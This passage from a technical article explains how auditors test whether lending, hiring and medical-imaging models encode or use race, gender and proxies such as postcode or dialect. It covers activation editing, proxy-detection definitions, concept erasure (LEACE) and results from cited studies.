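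The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models inferred race. Morehouse, a men's college, also signals gender. Their best evidence that the models inferred race is that the edit shrank this gap too, even though its race direction came from names and explicit labels in a separate dataset. This is reasonable, but an edit at every layer might make a model less sensitive to many details of a résumé. Repeating the test with unrelated directions, and with pairs of colleges that differ in prestige but not in race, would help rule this out.

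#### Side effects

Ablating the same directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so Karvonen and Marks chose affine editing, which is gentler. It still lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.7 points, but Mistral's by only 0.1.

Gemma-3 12B also accepted more candidates after the edit, 67.0% instead of 53.5%. The edit must have done more than correct bias, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to that correction. If the races are equally represented and the gap between them is 12 points, raising everyone to the favoured race's rate adds only 6 points to the average. A gender gap of the same size could add another 6, for a total of 12, but the observed rise was 13.5 points.

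A better test would compare the edited decisions with decisions on résumés that contain no demographic cues. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) used this comparison to test instructions to ignore race and gender. The instructions mostly reduced the gaps, but made the answers less similar to those the models gave when the prompt didn't indicate the person's race or gender.

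### Race subspaces in admissions and hiring

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had much less success transferring an edit from one setting to another. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, invented profiles of college and job applicants whose names suggested one of four races. On one set of admissions profiles, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% when the same profiles had Black names.

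They located race with distributed alignment search. For each pair of applicants, they ran the model on the first applicant's profile with the second applicant's name and recorded the decision. They then trained a subspace in which swapping activations between the two applicants would produce the same decision as swapping the names. For Gemma, the best subspaces had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at the last token of the prompt. At the best layer, swapping activations produced the recorded decision for up to 85% of test pairs.

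To remove the bias, they replaced each applicant's component in this subspace with its average over the races. They measured bias from each profile's four decisions, one per race, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. The score is 100 times the standard deviation of those four numbers, averaged over the profiles, and ranges from 0 to 50. In admissions, averaging the component reduced Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 and raised acceptances by 5 points.

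A low score can also mean that the model has stopped working. Removing 500 random dimensions reduced the score to 0 because Gemma then rejected everyone. The following table therefore includes the change in the acceptance rate. Its results are for a subspace trained on admissions and applied elsewhere.

| New setting for Gemma | Score before | Race averaging: score (change in acceptances) | Removing random dimensions: score (change in acceptances) |
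|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 (+4 points) | 4.0 (+6 points) |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 (−37 points) | 6.5 (+23 points) |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 (+21 points) | 23.0 (−5 points) |

Nguyen and Tan count hiring as a success, but intervening on random dimensions worked almost as well there. In the bulleted-list format, race averaging made Gemma reject nearly everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole representation reduced the score to 5.1, about as much as race averaging did, so the race subspace contributed little. In LLaMA, intervening on the subspace did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

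### Why the two studies disagree

One study used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and the other used models with 2 to 3 billion. Larger models may represent race more consistently across prompts.

The methods also differ. Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios, which tends to cancel effects specific to any one of them, and they edited every layer and token. Nguyen and Tan trained each subspace to reproduce decisions in a single family of prompts, so it may capture only how race affects that answer. They also edited only one token at one layer. If a new prompt format moves the relevant computation to another layer, the edit won't change it.

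Karvonen and Marks also ran an easier test of transfer, because they derived their directions from scenarios that already included hiring decisions and then applied the directions to hiring. Their result shows that the directions work on longer and more realistic prompts, but not that they would work on a new kind of decision.

The measures could make the results look further apart than they are. Suppose changing the race alters the decision on 20 of 100 résumés, ten in favour of Black candidates and ten in favour of White. The gap in interview rates is zero, but Nguyen and Tan's score, applied to two races, would be 10. Many individual decisions can therefore depend on race even when the gap is under 2.5 points.

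The studies differ in all these respects at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. Applying the averaged directions to Gemma 2B in both prompt formats would be a useful start.

For now, an auditor shouldn't assume that a result from one task holds in another. If the lender tests its model on mortgage applications, then uses it for car loans or reformats the application as a list, the auditor needs to repeat the test. Paired inputs take little enough compute to run on every prompt the lender uses. If an edit from the old task has no effect in the new one, the direction may be wrong for the new task.

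### Chest X-rays: why predicting race is not enough

Several years earlier, medical imaging researchers had to distinguish between a network encoding an attribute and using it. Gichoya and colleagues had shown that networks can predict patients' race from chest X-rays. They also found that the features of a disease-detection network could predict race, and concluded that such networks were likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

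In 2021, Glocker and colleagues tested this inference with the race probes described earlier. The probes did about as well on features from two other networks as on features from the disease network. One was trained on everyday photographs and no X-rays, and the other was a disease network trained only on White patients (AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79 for both). A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the disease network's last layer uses race. Glocker and colleagues compare the procedure to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity.

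They proposed three further checks:

- Resampling the test set gives each racial group the same age distribution and disease rate. For the label "no finding", differences in error rates between races largely disappeared, so they probably came from the mix of patients. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the network still detected fewer cases in Black patients.
- Multitask learning trains one network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its disease detection was about as good as before, which suggests that information about race and sex added little. It also predicted race much better than the disease network's features did, by about 0.17 in AUROC, so the disease network encoded race less strongly than it could have.
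- Feature inspection looks at the directions along which the representations vary most. In the multitask network, the first direction mainly separated the sexes, the second separated disease from no disease, and the third and fourth separated the races.

The inspection result suggests that race and disease are largely separate in the multitask network. But that isn't the network under audit, and small overlaps are hard to see in a plot. Statistical tests did find an association between Black patients and the disease network's score for pleural effusion. None of the three checks involves changing a representation and measuring the effect on the decision, so they can only make it more or less plausible that a network uses race. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but didn't claim to have ruled it out.

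### Removing attributes from medical models

More recent studies remove the attribute from the representation and measure how much worse the diagnosis becomes. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 patient characteristics and ten X-ray findings, using six image models not trained on the study's X-rays. They subtracted the part of each representation that a linear regression on the characteristic could predict, then retrained a linear classifier for the finding.

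Probes recovered sex with an average AUROC of 0.94, but removing it reduced the AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. The figures for race were 0.83 and 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover (0.77), but removing it caused the largest reduction, 0.018. The size of the reduction depended mainly on how strongly the characteristic was associated with the finding among the patients, which explained 51% of the variation. The strength of the encoding explained less than 1% more.

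A small drop in accuracy after retraining on representations without race doesn't show that the original classifier ignored race. The original may have used race to lower Black patients' scores, even if other features could replace race with no loss of accuracy. To test a deployed model, the auditor has to edit the representation and keep the rest of the model as it is.

#### Shortcut or shared biology

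Removing an attribute can make a model less accurate for two possible reasons. A model that detects glaucoma, for example, may treat older patients as more likely to have the disease because it is usually more common among them. Or glaucoma may change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so that removing age also removes signs of the disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the first a shortcut and the second an overlap.

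To distinguish a shortcut from an overlap, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of about the same age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis within these pairs, so a shortcut should stop helping the classifier, but an overlap should remain. Sharma retrained the classifier on the pairs and measured how much removing the age and sex directions reduced its performance, then subtracted the average reduction from removing directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

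Before any matching, removing age and sex reduced accuracy in all twelve cases (three models for each of four combinations of disease and dataset). In one small glaucoma dataset, AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.09, but the drop disappeared after matching on age. In four of the twelve cases, a small drop remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on sex as well. In those four cases, an auditor who matched only on age would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for biology.

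The test can miss a real overlap. Sharma created one deliberately by shifting diseased patients' representations along the age direction. In one retinal model, removing age and sex then lowered performance across all patients by 0.125, but the matched test showed an effect of only 0.007 because the retrained classifier recovered much of the lost signal from correlated features. Sharma estimates that the smallest effect the test can detect is about 0.005.

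Further training can also change how much a model relies on an attribute. When Sharma fine-tuned a retinal model on the small glaucoma dataset, the model's AUROC barely changed, but the correlation between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A lender that retrains its model therefore needs a new audit even if accuracy stays the same.

#### Gaps that remain after removal

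Removing race doesn't necessarily remove racial gaps in performance. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the average gap in AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.071 before removing race and 0.070 afterwards. Part of this gap between groups is probably noise, since the best of four estimates will exceed the worst even when the model performs equally well for all the groups.

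Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, corrected for this kind of noise in 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. No model showed a significant racial difference in AUROC. But when every group had the same cutoff for a positive result, false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The same pattern appeared with an image encoder with random weights, so a racial gap in errors can arise even if the encoder has learned nothing about race.

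Removing encoded attributes reduced an age disparity in Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray study. They edited the BiomedCLIP encoder's representations so that a linear model could no longer predict age, sex or race from them, then retrained the classifiers. Before removal, the rate at which the classifiers wrongly cleared patients was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the reference age group. After removal, the gap was 5.4 points. The gap between Black and White patients also narrowed, from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the change was not statistically significant.

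### What a non-zero effect shows

If editing part of the representation changes the model's decisions, that part can affect decisions on inputs like those tested. To conclude that the model uses race, the auditor also has to rule out several ways an edit can mislead.

The direction may include more than race, because a difference in means includes any average difference between the groups, such as income. Computing the direction from paired applications that differ only in racial cues, as Karvonen and Marks did with invented scenarios, reduces this problem.

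The edited representation may also lie outside the normal range. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for this by measuring how far the edited representation lies from the average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. The auditor should set the cutoff using unedited representations, because in 1,024 dimensions even ordinary ones typically lie about 32 units from the average on this scale.

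An interchange can even activate a pathway that plays no part in the model's normal decisions. Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is +1 for Black applicants and −1 for White applicants, and the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for everyone, but the approval score depends on it. This model doesn't use race. Now take the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and swap a White applicant's component along it for a Black applicant's:

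$$(-1,\, 0) \;\to\; (0,\, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, so the approval score changes. Swapping the whole representation would have given $(1, 0)$ and left the score unchanged.

This happens in real models too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from Makelov and colleagues in which swapping along one direction reduced a language model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while swapping the whole component containing that direction changed it by only 8%. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). The risk is greatest when the auditor searches for the direction with the largest effect, as in distributed alignment search. Using a difference in means would have avoided the problem in the two-number example. A simple check is to compare the result with that of swapping the whole representation.

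### What a zero effect leaves open

An edit may have no effect because the model can reach the same decision another way. When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often compensate, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes as self-repair. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a component contributes 0.5 to the score for the correct answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because other components make up the remaining 0.3.

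Testing components one at a time can miss these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup components in GPT-2. Ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from the rest (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the primary components were removed distinguished them well (0.94). So if ablating the lender's race latents changes nothing, the auditor should leave them ablated and search again for backups.

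The auditor may also have edited the wrong direction or the wrong layer. In the mortgage study, adding the race difference at the middle layers reversed decisions, but adding it at the late layers had little effect. If paired applications show a racial gap that remains after an edit, the edit has missed at least some of the ways race affects the model's decisions.

An attribute that has no effect on one decision can still affect another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rated women as more qualified and hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them. An audit of interview decisions alone would have missed the difference in pay.

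Finally, a result that isn't statistically significant may only reflect a small sample. Askari and Golnari addressed this in a related analysis with equivalence tests, which count an effect as zero only if its whole confidence interval falls within a margin around zero. An auditor of the lender's model might set the margin at 1 percentage point beforehand. If the confidence interval for the effect of race on approvals runs from −0.4 to 0.7 points, the auditor can report that any effect is smaller than 1 point. If it runs from −3 to 4 points, the test is inconclusive.

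## How proxies are detected

Even if editing the race direction changes no decisions, a lender's model may still rely on a proxy such as postcode. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines what counts as a proxy and shows how to search for proxies in simple models.

### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues treat a model as a program. They split it into an intermediate computation, such as a check on the postcode, and the rest of the program, which receives its result. The program uses a proxy for race if the result of any such computation is strongly associated with race and affects the decision.

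Suppose that equal numbers of applicants come from four postcodes, two entirely White and two entirely Black, and a bank lends only in one White postcode and one Black one. Postcode predicts race perfectly, but the bank uses it only to compute whether an applicant lives in one of the two chosen postcodes. That result is unrelated to race, so this is not proxy use.

To separate such cases, Datta and colleagues measure association in both directions. Write $P$ for the result of the intermediate computation, $A$ for race and $H$ for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The association is

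$$1 - \frac{H(P \mid A) + H(A \mid P)}{H(P, A)},$$

which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The postcode itself scores 0.5, because it determines race but race leaves two possible postcodes. A check for whether the postcode is a Black one scores 1, and the bank's actual criterion scores 0. A measure of how well $P$ predicts $A$ alone would have given postcode a perfect score, and would condemn almost any model with enough inputs.

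Influence is the probability that a decision changes when the auditor replaces the computation's result for one random applicant with the result for another and leaves everything else unchanged.

This test can detect discrimination even when approval rates are equal across groups. In an example adapted from the original paper, a bank approves applicants from White postcodes if they are keen to borrow, and applicants from Black postcodes if they are not keen and so will probably turn the loan down. If half of each group is keen, the bank approves 50% of both. Yet the check for a Black postcode has an association of 1 with race. Its influence is 0.5, because replacing its result at random changes the result half the time, and each change reverses the decision.

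### The search and the human judgement

The detection algorithm computes both scores for every expression in the program and returns the expressions that exceed both thresholds. Each result, called a witness, consists of the computation and its location in the program. Datta and colleagues prove that the search returns every case that fits their definition and nothing else. The search can be slow because a program may contain exponentially many expressions. Their implementation covers linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists, but not deep networks.

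A person then has to judge whether each use is acceptable. US law, for example, may excuse a proxy that serves a business necessity. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult census data with gender removed and found that its first split was on relationship status, whose values "husband" and "wife" reveal gender. They expected a human judge to reject that use. In a tree trained on Japanese credit records, the first split was on whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness had a stronger association with gender (0.020) than the final decision did (0.005), but a lender could defend using it. A witness helps the judge by identifying the exact computation to consider.

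The verdict on whether a model uses a proxy depends on how the model is written as well as on what it decides. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's input-output behaviour can meet four requirements that each seem reasonable. One of them is that a model should not avoid being flagged by inferring race from other inputs instead of reading it from a field. A proxy's effect can cancel out when its computation is combined with the rest of the model, so two models that make identical decisions can get different verdicts.

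A neural network has no written expressions to go through, so the auditor has to choose which parts to test. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds share only some of their latents, so two auditors could easily end up with different lists of proxies for the same model.

### Scoring directions and latents

For a network, each direction or latent takes the place of an expression. The auditor can measure a latent's association with race by its AUROC, across all applicants and within each repayment label, counting a score of 0.3 as equal to 0.7 because a latent may fire less for Black applicants. To measure influence, the auditor gives applicant $x$ the activation of a randomly chosen applicant $x'$ and runs the remaining layers. With $f_i$ for the latent's activation and $d_i$ for its direction, the edited representation is

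$$z' = z + \big(f_i(x') - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i .$$

Starting from the original $z$ preserves the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so any change in the decision comes from the latent and not from that error.

The following four latents are invented. The auditor flags a latent if its AUROC is at least 0.60 and swapping it changes at least 1% of decisions.

| What the latent responds to | AUROC for race | Decisions changed | Flagged? |
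|---|---|---|---|
| Names of certain neighbourhoods | 0.74 | 6% | Yes |
| Surnames | 0.81 | 0.1% | No |
| Debt compared with income | 0.62 | 15% | Yes |
| Missed payments in the past year | 0.54 | 18% | No |

The surname latent predicts race best but barely affects decisions, so a search based on encoding alone would have wrongly ranked it first. Debt relative to income is a proxy by this definition, though most people would accept its use in lending. Using the neighbourhood latent is harder to defend. The latent for missed payments narrowly avoids being classed as a proxy, although it is slightly associated with race and has the largest influence of the four.

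*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* compares the two kinds of score on Gemma-2-9B. The model had to assign a race or gender to lists of names, which often signal one, and to lists of professions, where the answer can only be a stereotype. For each latent, the researchers computed its correlation with the demographic label and estimated how much zeroing it would change the log-probability of the model's answer. They then zeroed either the top 100 latents per layer by correlation, the top 100 by estimated effect, or only the latents on both lists. The latents on both lists most closely match the definition of proxy use.

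Zeroing the influential latents reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions and preserved the model's ability to recognise the race or gender of a name. For a third task, guessing how much education a profession requires, zeroing the correlated latents worked better, and zeroing the influential ones made the answers more skewed. An auditor who relied on either score alone would have chosen the less effective latents for some of these tasks.

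### Attributes spread over many weak parts

Screening parts one at a time can pass a model that encodes race almost perfectly, as in the earlier example of 100 weak latents. In general, if $n$ independent, normally distributed latents with a standard deviation of 1 each average $\delta$ higher for Black applicants, their sum averages $n\delta$ higher, but its standard deviation grows only to $\sqrt{n}$. The AUROC of the sum is

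$$\Phi\!\left(\delta \sqrt{n/2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In that example $\delta$ was 0.2, so the AUROC is 0.56 for one latent, 0.76 for 25 and 0.92 for all 100. No latent comes near the threshold of 0.60 on its own.

The auditor could instead flag any latent that differs significantly between the groups, but this works only with a lot of data. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, a test that corrects for the number of comparisons requires a difference of about 4.7 standard errors. The auditor would detect about four in ten of these weak latents with 1,000 applicants from each group, but probably none with 200.

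The calculation depends heavily on the latents being independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1 within groups, all 100 together would reach an AUROC of only 0.67.

Sparse autoencoders can make this problem worse because their training favours few active latents per input, not few latents per attribute. Suppose 50 latents each respond to one neighbourhood, and each fires for a different 2% of Black applicants and for no White applicants. Each latent alone predicts race with an AUROC of only 0.51, but together they identify every Black applicant. No applicant activates more than one of these latents, so the decomposition is about as sparse as possible.

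Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses cases where many proxies are individually weak but strong together. Fitting one probe to all the latents and the reconstruction error catches this kind of encoding. To test whether the model uses the encoding, the auditor can swap whole groups of latents at once, for example every latent with an AUROC above 0.52, and compare the effect with that of swapping random groups of the same size.

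#### Searching over combinations

For linear models, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, replace the search over single parts with a search over all weighted combinations. If the model's score is $\hat{Y} = \sum_i \beta_i X_i$, they count as a component any sum

$$P = \sum_i \alpha_i \beta_i X_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

The association of $P$ with race is their squared correlation, and its influence is $\mathrm{Var}(P)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})$.

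Fractional weights matter because a combination can pass both thresholds when neither of its parts does. For example, let $R$ be race and $N$ an unrelated variable, both scaled to have variance 1. The score is the sum of a payment-history term and a surname term, and the thresholds are 0.75 for association and 0.50 for influence.

| Component | Value | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | $3R + 4N$ | 0.36 | 0.74 |
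| Surname | $2R - N$ | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Whole score | $5R + 3N$ | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Surname plus 70% of payment history | $4.1R + 1.8N$ | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Only the last row exceeds both thresholds. It counts as part of the model because adding the remaining 30% of payment history to it gives the full score.

The same measures detect the 100 weak latents when applied to their sum. If the approval score is that sum and the two groups are the same size, each latent has an association of 0.01 and an influence of 0.005, while the sum has an association of 0.5 and an influence of 1.

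The search looks for the most influential combination among those that exceed the association threshold. If even that one has too little influence, the model has no proxy under this definition. The exact problem can be intractable, so Yeom and colleagues also give a faster approximation that may raise false alarms but can still show that no proxy exists. This suits an auditor who wants to certify a model, since a false alarm leads only to more checking.

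The method applies directly to the last layer of a network, where the approval score is a weighted sum of activations. When concepts are correlated, ICON attributes what they share to only one of them, while this method does not. Both methods detect only linear association.

### Indirect cues in language models

A loan application written in free text may signal race through wording, place names or subject matter, and a model may process these cues differently from a stated race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* separates direct mentions of race in clinical notes from indirect ones, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter. The researchers trained a probe for each kind of mention on three language models and looked for neurons in the last four layers whose output pointed in the probe's direction. The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly. Those matched to direct mentions mostly promoted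 racial terms, while those matched to indirect mentions mostly promoted the names of countries and regions.

The researchers then asked the models to guess patients' race from indirect cues alone. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Flipping the sign of the direct-mention neurons and amplifying them eliminated this error, while doing the same to the indirect-mention neurons only reduced it. The task may partly explain this difference, because neurons that help to produce racial labels matter more when the answer must be a racial label. The indirect-mention neurons could matter more in a loan decision, where the output contains no such label.

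#### Different cues, different conclusions

The choice of cue can reverse an audit's conclusion. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask three language models for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement.

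For each cue, they recorded how the answers differed from those given to the same prompts without a cue. When different kinds of cue signalled the same race, these shifts had an average correlation of about 0.66. When the same kind of cue signalled different races, the correlation was 0.98. The shifts therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Tonneau and colleagues compared individual cues with the direction most cues agreed on, and found that a single cue gave the opposite direction 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. Dialect and earlier conversations disagreed with the majority most often. An auditor who varies only the applicant's name would be using the cue that best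 matches the majority, and would learn little about the others.

#### Phrasing and signed names

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) compared the effect of phrasing with that of a name. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style contained features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I". The other avoided them.

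Requests in the women-associated style got less formal responses for all three kinds of document. In most of the models tested, they also got simpler and more readable emails and job applications. The style of the request explained only part of this, so the models were not just copying it. When the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name, the name had almost no effect.

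Probes on a small Llama model recovered the phrasing style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, where chance is 50%. An auditor who searched for gender by looking for names would have found a cue that the model encodes but that made almost no difference to the output. This comparison is loose because most of the results on names and phrasing come from GPT-4, whose activations the researchers could not examine. The 98.8% is also the accuracy for detecting the rewritten style. A probe for users' actual gender would score much lower, because many women don't write in that style and many men do.

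#### Topics of conversation

A conversation's topic can also act as a proxy. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) attached questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to about 34,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. They then used regression to predict the resulting advice from the user's demographics, the conversation's topic and many features of its language.

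Topics were generally the best predictors. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talking about budgets or job searches lowered it. Younger users discussed job searches more often and received slightly lower recommendations.

The gaps between demographic groups were small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, those for the two most distant groups were $360 apart on average, while individual conversations could shift a recommendation by up to $20,000. Including topics in the regression reduced the influence of demographic features by about 14%, so topics account for a modest part of the group differences.

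The models also had trouble identifying users' demographics. When asked directly, Kimi K2.6 identified only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency, better than always guessing the largest group would. Linear probes on two other models generally beat chance, but only slightly.

#### Clinical summaries

A model's output can contain information about race without naming it. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Llama-3.1-8B summarised hospital stays, and fewer than 1% of its summaries named a racial or ethnic group. A simple classifier using the words and two-word phrases in the summaries still predicted the patient's recorded race with 33.5% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common groups. Instructing Llama to be neutral about demographics barely changed the accuracy (33.1%).

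The classifier did about as well on summaries written by clinicians (32.8%), so much of the signal probably comes from the medical content, such as conditions that are more common in one group. The researchers also trained a version of the model to make race hard to detect in one of its vectors. The accuracy of probes on that vector fell almost to chance, at 20.3%, but the classifier still predicted race from the summaries with 31.0% accuracy. If a second model used these summaries to make decisions, an auditor who had checked only that vector would miss the information about race that the text passes on.

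### When the model shows no sign of inferring race

The hardest case for an encoding audit is a proxy that changes decisions even though the model shows no sign of having inferred the attribute. Tonneau and colleagues found one in OLMo-2, an open language model. When they asked it to guess the race of users who wrote in African American English, it never answered "Black". Yet its answers to prompts in African American English and in standard English differed more than those of the other two models tested. Its average outcome for the dialect was 4% higher, 8% higher or 8% lower, depending on the task.

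The researchers conclude that the linguistic form of a cue can affect a model even when the model makes no measurable inference about the user. For example, reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and prompts in African American English had a lower reading level. But the researchers measured inference by asking the model, and OLMo-2 recognised Black users only 65% of the time even when the prompt stated their race, so its failure to answer "Black" is weak evidence about what its activations contain.

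In *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates the model's activations into text. By the end of the prompt, the translations mentioned a nationality for seven of the nine prompts with one subtle Colombian cue, compared with two of the ten neutral prompts. Only one of the nine mentioned Colombia, so this small pilot is very weak evidence. They also cite stronger evidence from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, whose probes recovered demographic attributes from indirect cues with AUROCs of up to 0.995 in models that refused over 98% of direct questions about those attributes.

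Other work suggests that a model can become more biased where it recognises race less. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested a language model before and after alignment, the further training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. When asked to pair the words "black" and "white" with negative and positive words, the original model made the stereotyped pairing 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%. When the prompts contained racially distinctive names, the rate after alignment was 38.5%. The researchers suggest that aligned models interpret an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so they do not apply what they learned about avoiding racial bias.

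*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan et al., 2026) reports a similar gap for other attributes. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer a loaded question about someone described as Muslim or named Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day. Across the open-weight models tested, bias on questions without enough information to answer was over six times as high with such cues as with explicit labels. The study left race out because human annotators did not agree on any of the candidate cues for it. Racial cues in text may often be individually weak, and part-by-part screening fails on such cues.

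A model that represents a dialect more common in one racial group encodes some information about race, but the signal can be weak. Suppose a model denies everyone who writes in African American English, and that 10% of Black applicants and 1% of White applicants do so. If nothing else in the representation tracks race, no probe for race can exceed an AUROC of 0.545. An auditor looking for a race direction would find almost no signal, although the model denies one in ten Black applicants because of how they write. If everyone in the audit sample wrote in standard English, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

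An audit for proxies should therefore start from the model's decisions. The auditor can rank the model's parts by their influence on those decisions, then check which of them differ between racial groups among the applicants the lender serves. Paired applications should vary several cues, including names, dialect and neighbourhood, and the auditor should report each result separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

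Each cue also needs a control, because it changes more than the applicant's apparent race, as the experiment with historically Black colleges showed. For dialect, the auditor could rewrite the same applications in informal English not associated with race. If approvals fall just as much, the model is probably responding to formality. That would still be proxy use if informal writing is more common among Black applicants, and someone would have to decide whether a lender has any good reason to consider formality.

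## Erasing an attribute and checking what remains

A lender whose model encodes race can try to remove that information with concept erasure, which transforms each representation so that a stated class of predictors can no longer recover race. This supports the strongest form of the claim "race is not encoded", because the auditor has deliberately removed race and then tried to find it again. The claim covers only the transformed representation, so it applies to the deployed model only if the lender runs the eraser inside that model.

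### Linear guardedness and LEACE

A representation linearly guards race if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Equal group means are enough for this, as the discussion of probes showed. *LEACE* also proves the converse. Let $p$ be the share of Black applicants, so that the best constant guess is $p$. If no logistic probe beats that guess, then moving the probe's weights slightly away from zero cannot lower the loss, so the gradient there must be zero:

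$$\mathbb{E}[(p - a)\,z] = -\mathrm{Cov}(z, a) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0.$$

The group means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ must therefore be equal.

Many transformations equalise the means, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE is the affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) that does so with the smallest mean squared change. It first whitens the representations, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. It then projects out the direction that separates the group means, and finally reverses the whitening. With $W$ for the whitening matrix, $P$ for the projection onto that direction and $\mu$ for the overall mean,

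$$r(z) = z - W^{-1} P\, W (z - \mu).$$

For two groups this simplifies. Let $d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ and let $w$ be the weights of the best linear probe, from Hai and Li's formula. Then

$$r(z) = z - \frac{w \cdot (z - \mu)}{w \cdot d}\; d .$$

LEACE moves each applicant along the difference in means, by an amount that depends on the probe's score.

In the earlier example, two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each racial group. If White applicants average $(0, 0)$, Black applicants average $(1, 0)$, and the groups are equal in size, then $d = (1, 0)$, $w = (1, -0.8)$ and $\mu = (0.5, 0)$. An applicant at $(2, 1)$ has a score of $1.5 - 0.8 = 0.7$, so LEACE moves them to $(1.3, 1)$. LEACE replaces every applicant's first coordinate with 0.5 plus 0.8 times the second, so both groups now average $(0.5, 0)$.

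Affine editing, the method used on the hiring models, would also equalise the means here by setting the first coordinate to 0.5 for everyone. But its mean squared change is 1.25, compared with 0.61 for LEACE, which keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second.

No information about race remains in this example, because the second coordinate has the same distribution in both groups. This happens whenever the data are normally distributed with the same covariance in each group, which is rarely true of real representations.

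### A check that cannot fail

An auditor can test an eraser by fitting a linear probe to the erased representations and checking whether its AUROC is 0.5. This test gives no evidence about new applicants if it uses the data that the eraser was fitted to. LEACE makes the group means in that sample identical, so the best logistic probe gives everyone the same score and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, however strongly the model encoded race.

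New applicants differ because the eraser only estimates the group means. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a rough upper limit on what a linear probe could then recover. If the original signal was strong, and LEACE was fitted to $n$ people with representations of $k$ numbers, the limit is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}}\right).$$

For the lender's 1,024 numbers and 10,000 applicants, 10% of them Black, this is an AUROC of 0.77. With 100,000 applicants it is 0.59. A real probe would do worse, because it would have to learn the leftover direction from its own data.

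He and colleagues also measured this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". They used LEACE to erase one label at a time from the representations of four image encoders. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data in every run. On photographs of other people, they averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

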